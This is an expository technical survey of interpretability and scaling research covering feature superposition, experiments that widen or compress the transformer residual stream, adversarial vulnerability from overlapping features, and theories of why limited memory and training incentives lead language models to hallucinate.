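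It is also uncertain whether training finds such solutions. In one series of the survey's experiments, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. In an early version, the network appeared to handle more features than it had neurons, but later work traced this result to an unintended mixing of the features in the target. On a corrected task, training with squared error produced a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest. Training with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, led the network to spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. Squared error had produced superposition for storage in the toy models, but it did not produce shared computation here.

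### Testing language models for error correction

Even if each layer can tolerate a little interference, errors could build up over dozens of layers. The theory of Hänni and colleagues therefore includes layers that remove interference from the vector while preserving genuine features. In a model that does this, a change along one feature's direction should have a larger effect than an equally large change spread over two features.

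Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They obtained candidate feature directions by averaging the difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The test has three steps:

1. Rotate a residual-stream vector in an early layer toward one candidate direction, keeping its length fixed, until the effect near the end of the model reaches a threshold.
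2. Repeat this for a second direction and for mixtures of the two.
3. Fit an exponent p that describes how much further the mixtures must go, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction alone.

If p = 2, mixtures have the same effect as pure directions. If p is higher, the model is more sensitive to pure directions than to mixtures. A perturbation along an equal mixture of two directions to which the model is equally sensitive then has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to have the same effect as one along either direction alone. The increase is about 5% at p = 2.3 and can never exceed 41%.

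In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts and about 2.2 for two other kinds of candidate features. It was close to 2 for random directions and for averaged differences between unrelated texts. The averaged differences are a good control because they use the same procedure with the meaning removed. Rotating the candidate directions toward random ones gradually lowered the exponent to 2. The main result held in all six models.

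Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the test to a toy network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. The exponents were 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 along directions only moderately well aligned with them. The true exponents in language models could therefore be higher than the measured ones.

Superposition was designed into the toy network, but in the language models it is only inferred, and fairly indirectly. The 33 directions from matched prompts would easily fit at right angles in a stream with thousands of dimensions, so the model could favor all of them without having more features than dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that the model pulls unusual vectors back toward the region where normal ones lie, without correcting individual features. In preliminary experiments, they also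 found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Loss that falls in proportion to width

If interference limits how well a model predicts, widening the model should reduce its errors by a predictable amount. In d dimensions, the squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages 1/d, so doubling the width halves that average.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this idea in a variant of the toy models where some features were much more common than others. They controlled superposition through *weight decay*, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss was roughly the total frequency of the features it left out. When they reversed the term so that it pushed every feature's vector toward length 1, the network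 stored all the features with overlap, and its loss fell approximately as 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions. At the same width, more superposition also meant a lower loss.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output layer as that feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. To compare losses, they fitted

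L = C/dᵃ + L₀

where L₀ is a remainder that does not depend on model size. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. By this fit, doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on size.

Superposition was manipulated in the toy model, but in the language models it was only inferred from the geometry of the output layer. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis did not measure the intermediate layers and that the fit does not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. The overlaps are also weak evidence, since rows with random directions would show the same 1/d pattern. Basri and Jacobs showed that a suitable final vector can compensate for overlapping rows, so the overlaps need not cause errors on likely tokens.

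The exponent may have another origin. In the Chinchilla models, from DeepMind's 2022 study of model size, the number of parameters grew roughly as the width to the power 2.52, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. Together, these imply that this part of the loss fell roughly as the width to the power −0.88, which Liu and colleagues count as further agreement with their theory. But any explanation of the 0.35 would give the same result, including one in which parameter storage or depth is the limiting factor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in the transformer layers must also contribute to the loss, and suggest that this contribution might shrink at a similar rate because designers choose depth and width together.

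### How an attacker can exploit overlap

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. For example, a classifier might label an altered image of a truck as a car, even though it still looks like a truck. Superposition is one possible explanation. Normally few features are active, and a negative bias suppresses the little interference they cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that their combined interference exceeds the bias.

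Suppose 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Activating each at a strength of 0.025 adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as activating the target at full strength. Ordinary inputs would almost never activate all 400 in this way, but an attacker could design an input that does. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed.

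Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition directly. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most evidence. A matrix E first compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To make the network prefer class b to class a, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

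Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where w_a and w_b are the two classes' rows in the output matrix. The formula changes the evidence for unrelated classes too, to the extent that their directions overlap with the difference between the two rows. Attacks found by a standard search algorithm closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

When the compressed vector had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attacks failed. Changing the width could have affected more than superposition, so Stevinson and colleagues also kept the width fixed and added classes, which made the network steadily more vulnerable. In another variant, they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

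Overlap also explained why an attack on one network sometimes works on another. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strongly correlated inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

These experiments show that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted bottlenecks of different widths into classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For each attack, they compared the shifts in the scores of uninvolved classes with the shifts predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. This experiment also manipulated superposition, but the correlation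 measures how well the overlaps predict the form of the attacks, not how often the attacks succeed. Shi and colleagues report that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant across the bottleneck widths, so these classifiers must have had other weaknesses.

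## Experiments that measure or widen the residual stream

Experiments on small networks show that overlapping features can cause errors, but not whether a large language model's residual stream has too few dimensions. Researchers have studied this by measuring how many dimensions a trained model uses, and by changing the stream's width while keeping the model's other computations almost the same. The measurements suggest that models use surprisingly few dimensions, yet widening the stream still improves their predictions slightly.

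### Seven directions out of 4,096

If we nudge a residual-stream vector slightly at one layer, the effect on the next layer depends on the direction of the nudge. A matrix called the *Jacobian* describes this effect for all directions at once, and multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of an early nudge on the final vector. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed these matrices for three models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They then calculated an effective rank for the products:

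effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it scales a set of perpendicular directions. If a matrix scales k of these directions equally and maps the rest to zero, its effective rank is k.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone but only 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 across 42 layers. Much of this narrowing comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank across all layers fell from about 326 with random starting weights to 42 at the end of pretraining.

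A low effective rank can mean that a few directions grow, not that the others disappear, so it does not establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the bottleneck limits how many independent features can travel from the input to the output. If a layer stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank is about 3,760. Three such layers in a row stretch the same direction a thousandfold, and their combined effective rank is 1.06, although the original vector is still exactly recoverable. With limited numerical precision, a large enough imbalance would destroy information, but the effective rank does not indicate when that happens.

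Low sensitivity can even indicate that a model protects information. A layer that rounds each of 100 values to 0 or 1 ignores almost all small nudges but still passes on up to 100 bits. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found indirect evidence of error correction, which would have a similar effect. The Jacobians also describe only small changes around particular inputs, so different texts could depend on different directions. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix covers a single token position, so it leaves out whatever attention retrieves from other positions.

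### Variation near the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured how much the vectors vary between prompts, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The starting point was the output-layer row of the token that the model predicts. Guda removed the part of each vector that lies along this row, then found the directions in which the remaining vectors differed most. The *participation ratio* determined how many of these directions to count:

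PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. For prompts that call for a one-token answer, the result was in the single digits and did not grow with model width. Guda infers that wider models mostly add dimensions that have little direct influence on the next token.

The procedure caps the count at 12, so it could not have found a large number, although the single-digit results lie below the cap. The participation ratio also gives little weight to directions with low variance. If one direction has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each, those hundred directions contain half the variance, but the participation ratio is only about 4. The prompts matter too, since questions with one-word answers require the model to make relatively few distinctions.

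Guda's interventions show that language models can depend on directions with low variance. Disrupting the highest-variance directions changed the output immediately, and disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. The remaining thousands of dimensions varied little between prompts and had only weak direct effects on the next token, but generation depended on them at every step.

### Several streams in parallel

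Widening an ordinary transformer's stream also enlarges its attention and feed-forward layers. *Hyper-connections*, a design from the Chinese company ByteDance, largely avoid this. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single vector at each token position with n vectors of the same width. Each layer then works as follows:

1. It takes a weighted sum of the n vectors as its input, which therefore has the usual width.
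2. A small n-by-n matrix mixes the n vectors with one another.
3. The layer adds its output to each of them, with a separate weight for each.

In the main version, these weights depend on the token. Suppose layer 3 computes something that only layer 20 uses. In an ordinary model, the layers in between receive it too. With several streams, the model can store it in one that those layers mostly don't use. The model adds the streams before the output layer, so the maximum rank of the output layer stays the same.

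Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens:

| Design | Validation loss | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 2.811 | 62.5% |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 | 62.3% |
| 2 streams | 2.802 | 63.0% |
| 4 streams | 2.781 | 63.8% |
| 8 streams | 2.778 | 62.8% |

Four streams increased the number of parameters by only 0.03%, and going from four to eight lowered the loss only slightly further. In a 7-billion-parameter model, four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559 and raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 71.0%.

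At larger scale, hyper-connections can make training unstable. In a 27-billion-parameter model trained by DeepSeek, the mixing matrices of successive layers compounded until they amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) fixed this by requiring the entries of each mixing matrix to be nonnegative and each row and column to sum to 1, so that mixing preserves the average of the streams. With this constraint, the largest amplification was about 1.6, and the final training loss was 0.021 below that of the ordinary model. Training took 6.7% longer, even with specialized code to speed up moving the larger state in and out of memory.

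The constraint may reduce the benefit of having separate streams. Suppose two streams exchange 20% of their content at every layer. Each layer then shrinks the difference between them to 60% of its previous size, so only 0.6% of it remains after ten layers. The streams can store different things for longer only if the learned matrices mix them less. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites analyses that found uneven use of the streams and redundancy between them, so the usable increase in width is probably less than fourfold.

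DeepSeek nevertheless adopted the constrained design for its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models. This affects interpretability research, because most of its techniques assume a single residual stream and need adapting to several, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out.

### A wide stream around narrower layers

*Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses one wide vector instead of several ordinary ones and divides a model's layers into four blocks. At the start of each block, a learned matrix compresses the wide vector to the usual width. The layers inside the block work as in an ordinary transformer, and another matrix expands the result, which is added to the wide vector. Because the conversion happens only at the edges of the blocks, it adds little overhead.

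Wang and colleagues trained models of 70 to 626 million parameters with a residual stream twice as wide as the layers, and these scaled better than ordinary models. According to the fitted scaling curves, an ordinary model needs 1.30 times as much computation to reach a loss of 3.00. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the wider residual stream reduced training loss by 0.021 and raised average accuracy by 1.14 percentage points.

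*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of varying width across layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. The best model had wide early and late layers and a narrow middle. Its narrowest layer was three quarters of the way through the model and had 30% of the ordinary width, or 480 dimensions in the 2-billion-parameter version. Dimensions that a narrow layer doesn't use bypass it unchanged, and later layers can use them again. The residual stream is therefore wider than in the ordinary model, even though the average layer is 11% narrower.

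This design reduced the loss at every size tested, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. Based on the fitted curves, it matches the loss of the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model with 22% less computation. Achieving this reduction in practice would require new software, because existing training code is written for models whose layers all have the same width.

Wu and colleagues also applied an entropy measure to the vectors of about 250,000 tokens, using the same kind of entropy as the effective rank above but scaled to run from 0 to 1. It fell almost to zero in the middle layers of the ordinary model and stayed higher in the variable-width model. A few directions with very large values could cause such a drop, so this does not prove that the ordinary model's middle layers carry little information. A model can perform better with narrower middle layers, which is stronger evidence that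 these layers don't need their full width for computation.

### Squeezing the stream to a few dozen numbers

Training a model across computers on the ordinary internet requires sending residual-stream vectors between them, which is slow. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compresses these vectors by a factor of 100 to 128 wherever they pass from one computer to the next. In a 2-billion-parameter model of width 4,096, this leaves 32 to 41 numbers per token. One small network compresses each vector and another expands it, while a few dozen coordinates bypass both networks.

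Compression raised the loss by about 0.24 to 0.30 (27–35% higher perplexity) in models of 2 and 3.5 billion parameters split into eight or more stages. The gap did not grow or close later in training. Each configuration was trained only once, but the effect is roughly ten times that of the widening experiments and is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change to the stream | Model size | Change in loss | Main cost or saving |
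|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-connections, 4 streams | 7 billion | −0.022 | Under 0.2% more computation, but more memory traffic |
| Constrained hyper-connections, 4 streams | 27 billion | −0.021 | 6.7% more training time |
| Hierarchical residuals, 2 times as wide | 6.9 billion | −0.021 | 1.2% more parameters; 7–8% slower in smaller models |
| Variable-width layers | 2 billion | −0.025 | 2.5% less computation, but needs new software |
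| Compression by 100–128 times | 2 and 3.5 billion | +0.24 to +0.30 | Far less data to send between computers |

The losses come from different datasets, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary residual streams neither leave most of their capacity unused nor severely lack capacity. If seven fixed directions carried everything that matters, a channel of 32 numbers should have been enough, yet it hurt performance. Part of that damage may come from compression making training harder, since a version without the bypass did worse.

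The gains from widening the residual stream are also small compared with the effect that Liu and colleagues attributed to superposition, in which size-dependent loss nearly halves each time width doubles. When Wang and colleagues doubled only the width of the residual stream in a 12-layer model, the loss fell by 0.027, less than 3% of what more computation could eventually remove according to their scaling curve. Crowding in the residual stream can therefore explain only a small part of the benefit of larger models. The comparison does not rule out interference inside the layers, whose inputs kept their original width.

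### More room, easier training or better access to earlier layers

Wang and colleagues came closest to separating the possible reasons for these gains. They added the parts of their design one at a time to a 12-layer model of width 768:

| Design | Validation loss | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.194 | |
| Extra normalization between blocks | 3.171 | 0.023 |
| Outer vector of ordinary width, with learned conversion | 3.157 | 0.014 |
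| Outer vector twice as wide | 3.130 | 0.027 |

More than half of the total gain does not depend on extra width. The extra normalization keeps the vector from growing too large, which presumably makes training easier. The last step is better evidence that a wider vector helps, though it also adds about 6 million parameters. Making the vector three or four times as wide improved results further, but only by about as much as expected from the added parameters.

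*Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) provides cleaner evidence about the effect of stream size, because its design stores the stream as a matrix whose size can change without changing the model's main computations. With model size, training data and computation held constant, a larger stream always gave a lower loss. A model with a stream of 4,096 numbers needed 23% less computation than one with 768 to reach the same loss. At equal stream sizes, the design and an ordinary GPT-2 model had training losses of 3.42 and 3.43, so the matrix format itself explains little of the gain.

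The bypass in variable-width transformers also seems to help by storing information for later. In a 500-million-parameter model, the design reduced the loss from 3.138 to 3.099. When Wu and colleagues filled the returning dimensions with zeros instead of their earlier contents, the loss was 3.124, so nearly two thirds of the gain disappeared.

A wider residual stream is of little use if the model cannot control what it writes to the stream and reads from it. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the weights for reading and mixing in their four-stream model and let it learn only the weights for writing, less than a third of the improvement remained. In the same study, two earlier methods that double the stream's width, AltUp and ResiDual, performed slightly worse than the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues likewise lost about half of their gain when they replaced the learned conversion matrices with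 fixed random ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the streams also need to mix. In a test by Xie and colleagues, learned mixing alone accounted for 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* cites later work in which removing the mixing largely preserved quality. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues added mixing first, while every layer still read from and wrote to all streams equally. If the streams started as identical copies, as in the original design, they would have stayed identical without mixing. Learned reading and writing might have achieved much the same improvement if added first.

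The effect of more room in the residual stream is hard to separate from the effect of better access to earlier layers, even in principle. With hyper-connections, the input to each layer is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier layers, whereas in an ordinary transformer all the weights are 1. *Attention residuals*, the method that lets later layers of Kimi K3 draw selectively on earlier ones, choose such weights directly. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, attention residuals lowered the loss of the 12-layer model by 0.037, and four-stream hyper-connections lowered it by 0.041. But a model that keeps the outputs of all earlier layers also has more memory than one that keeps only their sum.

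The amount of information the residual stream must carry is easier to identify in image models. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training models to turn noise into images. A model that predicts the clean image can discard the noise, while one that predicts a combination of image and noise has to carry the noise through every layer. Four constrained streams lowered FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 139.8 to 25.4 in the model that carries the noise, but only from 10.2 to 9.8 in the model that can discard it. The modest gains in language models look more like the smaller improvement, although no one has measured how much information next-token prediction requires the stream to carry.

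### Effects on recall and reliability

If a wider stream mainly gives a model more working space, it should help more with reasoning about a prompt than with recalling facts, because the parameters that store facts hardly change. Xie and colleagues' benchmark results partly fit this expectation. Their 27-billion-parameter model improved from 54.3% to 57.6% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. It gained about twice as many points on three tests that depend more on reasoning: BIG-Bench Hard (43.8% to 51.0%), the reading test DROP (47.0 to 53.9), and the math problems of GSM8K (46.7% to 53.8%).

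This is weak evidence, because the tests differ in difficulty and a higher score on TriviaQA could reflect either better storage or better retrieval. Benchmark results in small models are also inconsistent. In the 12-layer comparison, four-stream hyper-connections lowered the loss but also lowered the average benchmark score, from 46.9% for the ordinary model to 46.3%.

These studies mainly report loss and benchmark accuracy, and do not measure calibration or honesty. Lower loss means better token probabilities on average, but it does not show whether a model has become less likely to state something false with confidence. The studies also did not test whether a wider stream helps a model keep track of which property belongs to which person in a long prompt, where extra working space might help most.

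## Why limited storage favors confident false recall

Hyper-connections widen the residual stream but add very few parameters, so they should do little to increase the number of facts a model can store. A model that answers "Canberra" without help from the prompt gets the answer from its weights, which have limited storage. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that under certain assumptions the best use of limited memory is to recognize every fact and accept some false statements with the same confidence, rather than to forget some facts and say so.

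### How a matrix stores facts

Give each subject x a vector eₓ and each possible answer y a vector u_y, all of length 1, and let f(x) be the right answer for x. A matrix can then store many facts as a sum with one term per fact:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

Each term is a table of the products of every entry in the answer's vector with every entry in the subject's. Multiplying W by the vector for Australia gives the vector for Canberra plus the answer vectors for all other subjects, each scaled by how much its subject's vector overlaps with Australia's. The model then picks the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result.

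If the subjects' vectors are all at right angles, they don't interfere with each other. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d such vectors, so the matrix can store only d facts. Random vectors overlap slightly, but most of the resulting errors cancel. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random vectors, the number of facts can grow in proportion to d², the number of entries in the matrix, apart from logarithmic factors. By a rough calculation, a 768-by-768 matrix could store about 7,500 facts without error, with 50,257 possible answers, compared with 768 facts if the vectors were at right angles. Feed-forward layers can also store facts roughly in proportion to their parameters, so a larger feed-forward layer can compensate for a narrower residual stream.

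But overlap makes the facts harder to learn. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyzed the first few training steps of a one-layer transformer that has to find one relevant token in a sequence and recall its answer. If the sequence is short, the model can reach the best possible capacity with close to the minimum number of examples. Long sequences require either more parameters or more examples.

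False answers can also appear long before storage is full. In a simplified model, Nichani and colleagues found an early stage of training in which the answer depends only on the type of question. If asked for Australia's capital, a model at this stage would spread its probability over capitals in general, regardless of the country.

### About two bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and used each model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. Each biography gave a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which take about 47 bits to specify, and the name adds a few more. Each biography therefore takes up about 25 parameters, and a model the size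 of GPT-2 small could store roughly five million of them.

The figure depends on training. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Later estimates vary with the model and the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Morris and colleagues' 2025 estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits for a small transformer memorizing random labels.

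*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize N random facts perfectly. These models stored a nearly fixed number of bits per parameter, 2.04 to 2.19 on every dataset of at least 1,560 facts, even though the required width grew only with the logarithm of N. A width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. The total number of parameters grew much faster than the width because each new entity added its own row to the embedding, which held 99% of the parameters at that size.

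In another test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96. The required width rose from 6 to 45. From their figures, capacity works out at about 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and 1.8 with 96. Storage therefore seems to depend on the number of parameters, and width matters mainly because it helps determine that number. These capacities are hard to reconcile with their suggestion that language models may be able to store much more knowledge than earlier estimates imply.

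### The price of rejecting false statements

A model has to store answers and also detect when it has none. Guo and Li treat recall as a membership test. They select n facts at random from a huge collection of plausible statements and treat the rest as false. The model sees every fact in training and must then output, for any statement, a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is a fact.

Let μ_K be the distribution of the model's confidence on facts and μ_N its distribution on non-facts. When facts are a vanishingly small share of all statements, the minimum memory per fact is

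KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σₓ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how surprising the model's confidence on facts would be if it treated facts like any other statement. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Almost every statement is a non-fact, so μ_N describes the model's default behavior, and the model needs memory only to treat facts differently.

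Suppose the model accepts every fact with confidence 1, accepts a fraction ε of non-facts with confidence 1, and gives the rest 0. This is how a Bloom filter behaves, and so did the toy network that learned to single out a few tokens. On facts, the only confidence that occurs is 1. It has probability 1 under μ_K and ε under μ_N, so the sum has a single term:

KL = 1 × log₂(1/ε) = log₂(1/ε)

A counting argument gives the same answer. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states. In each state the model accepts about a fraction ε of all statements, so the chance that it accepts all of n randomly chosen facts is about εⁿ. A typical set of n facts has at least one state in which the model accepts them all only if 2^B × εⁿ is at least about 1, which means B ≥ n log₂(1/ε).

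A model that accepts 1% of false statements therefore needs at least 6.6 bits per fact, and one that accepts 0.01% needs at least 13.3. Each further bit halves this error rate, but no finite number of bits per fact brings it to zero if the supply of plausible statements is unlimited. If the supply is limited, a model could store an exact list, which would take about 31 bits per number for 10,000 random 13-digit numbers.

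Even 1% is a high error rate when a question has many possible answers. If a person never appears in the training data, all 365 possible birthdays count as non-facts. If the model accepts each with 1% probability, independently of the others, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks as true as a real fact. At 0.01%, the chance is 3.6%.

### Why some false statements get the same confidence as facts

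A model with too little memory could instead store some facts exactly and forget the others, or be moderately unsure about everything. The best strategy depends on how training penalizes errors. Guo and Li use *log loss*, which is −ln x for a fact that receives confidence x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact.

If the model has only 2 bits for each of the 10,000 random numbers in the earlier example, it can store an exact list of about 6% of them, but then it has no information about the rest. It could instead use the 2 bits per number to narrow the collection down to a shortlist that contains every fact and a quarter of the non-facts. It can't distinguish between statements on the shortlist, so it gives them all the same confidence and everything else 0. If training puts equal weight on facts and non-facts, the best shared confidence is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%.

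| Strategy with 2 bits per fact | Loss on facts plus loss on non-facts |
|---|---|
| Store nothing | 1.39 |
| Store 6% of facts exactly | 1.34 |
| Shortlist all facts and a quarter of non-facts | 0.63 |

The theorem shows that the shortlist is the only optimal strategy under log loss. Every fact gets the same confidence x*, a fraction q of non-facts also gets x*, and the remaining non-facts get 0. The memory per fact is log₂(1/q), so memory per fact alone determines q. No confidence threshold can reject the non-facts at x* without also rejecting every fact.

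The theorem allows the shared confidence to be low, though. In the example it is 80% because half of the training weight is on facts. If only one in 1,000 training statements were true, and the model had enough memory to keep all but 1% of non-facts off its shortlist, the best shared confidence would be just 9%. With equal weights and the same memory, it would be 99%. Limited memory explains why a model confuses some false statements with facts, but its confidence in them also depends on how training weights facts and non-facts.

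Suppose a model generating an answer has a shortlist of one true birthday and three or four false ones. If it were well calibrated, it would give each about a quarter of the probability, so it would often be wrong but not very confident.

### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the theorem on three small two-layer transformers. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the non-facts were other random strings. The models had 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, or about 0.6 to 2.2 per fact. Each training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts, and the researchers varied the weight on facts.

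In every model, some non-facts received confidence as high as the facts did. The overlap was clearest when the facts' confidence was concentrated around one value. Weighting facts more heavily improved recall but raised the model's confidence in many more non-facts. The divergence between the confidence distributions for facts and non-facts was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the models' losses, so the models came fairly close to the best possible use of memory. Their effective memory was close to 2 bits per parameter, the same figure that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Contrary to the theory, a low weight on facts spread out the confidence on both groups.

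The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained *LoRA* adapters, small low-rank matrices whose output is added to that of the original weights. The adapters had to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 ISBNs of real books. False ISBNs had a realistic four-digit prefix and a correct check digit. In twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, with no visible difference between random numbers and ISBNs. In one ISBN run, the adapters stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Even if they had used that memory optimally, about 9% of false ISBNs would have received the same confidence as real ones.

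The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. Guo and Li attribute this to the limitations of low-rank updates, but those can't fully explain it, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B that memorized random sequences. That adapter was trained with a learning rate ten times as high, so the low figure may partly reflect how Guo and Li trained theirs.

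These experiments confirm the shape of the errors under conditions close to the theorem's. They don't show that the same mechanism causes most false answers in a chatbot. The models judged whether a given string was on a list and were trained on an endless stream of labeled non-facts, while pretraining on ordinary text includes neither that task nor such a stream.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

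The theorem covers facts that a model cannot infer, such as phone numbers. Many real facts follow partly from others, and learning a pattern takes less memory than learning each case. The ISBN experiment provides little evidence about this, because the false ISBNs followed most of the same patterns as the real ones.

The assumption that facts are rare among all possible statements seems fairly safe, since there are many more wrong birthdays than right ones. Guo and Li also tested what happens when facts are less rare. Their models used 12–20% more memory than the minimum when facts were 0.3% or 3% of all statements, and 40–45% more when facts were 30%, but the models still gave some non-facts the same confidence as facts.

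The theorem assumes a closed world, in which any statement missing from the training data is false. In reality, such a statement may be true, but a model that rejected everything it had not read would at least not invent anything. The assumption makes the task easier, so the errors that occur under it are more notable.

**A fixed storage budget** is the most doubtful assumption for large models. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 could store 5.6 trillion bits, enough for a 50-bit biography of everyone alive more than ten times over. Guo and Li respond that much less than the total is available for random facts, because training favors common patterns and discourages pure memorization. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments support this. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge when each fact appeared 100 times, but only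 1.3 times less when each appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

A model may therefore fail to store a rare fact even when it has plenty of room. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. They attribute this to limited capacity. But at 2 bits per parameter, the model had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, so too few repetitions seem a more likely cause.

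### Too little evidence and a reward for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation that doesn't involve storage. It argues that pretraining produces false statements because some facts can't be learned from the data, and that later training rewards models for guessing.

For the first part, they turn a language model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it enough probability. They test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and prove that

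generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is small for questions such as when someone was born, and δ measures miscalibration. If nothing in the data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time, and nearly all birthdays the model generates are false.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the data. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample occur only once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 20% of further statements would concern birthdays missing from the sample. A calibrated model without special training, whatever its size, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

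This argument depends on calibration. A program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything, but it doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models.

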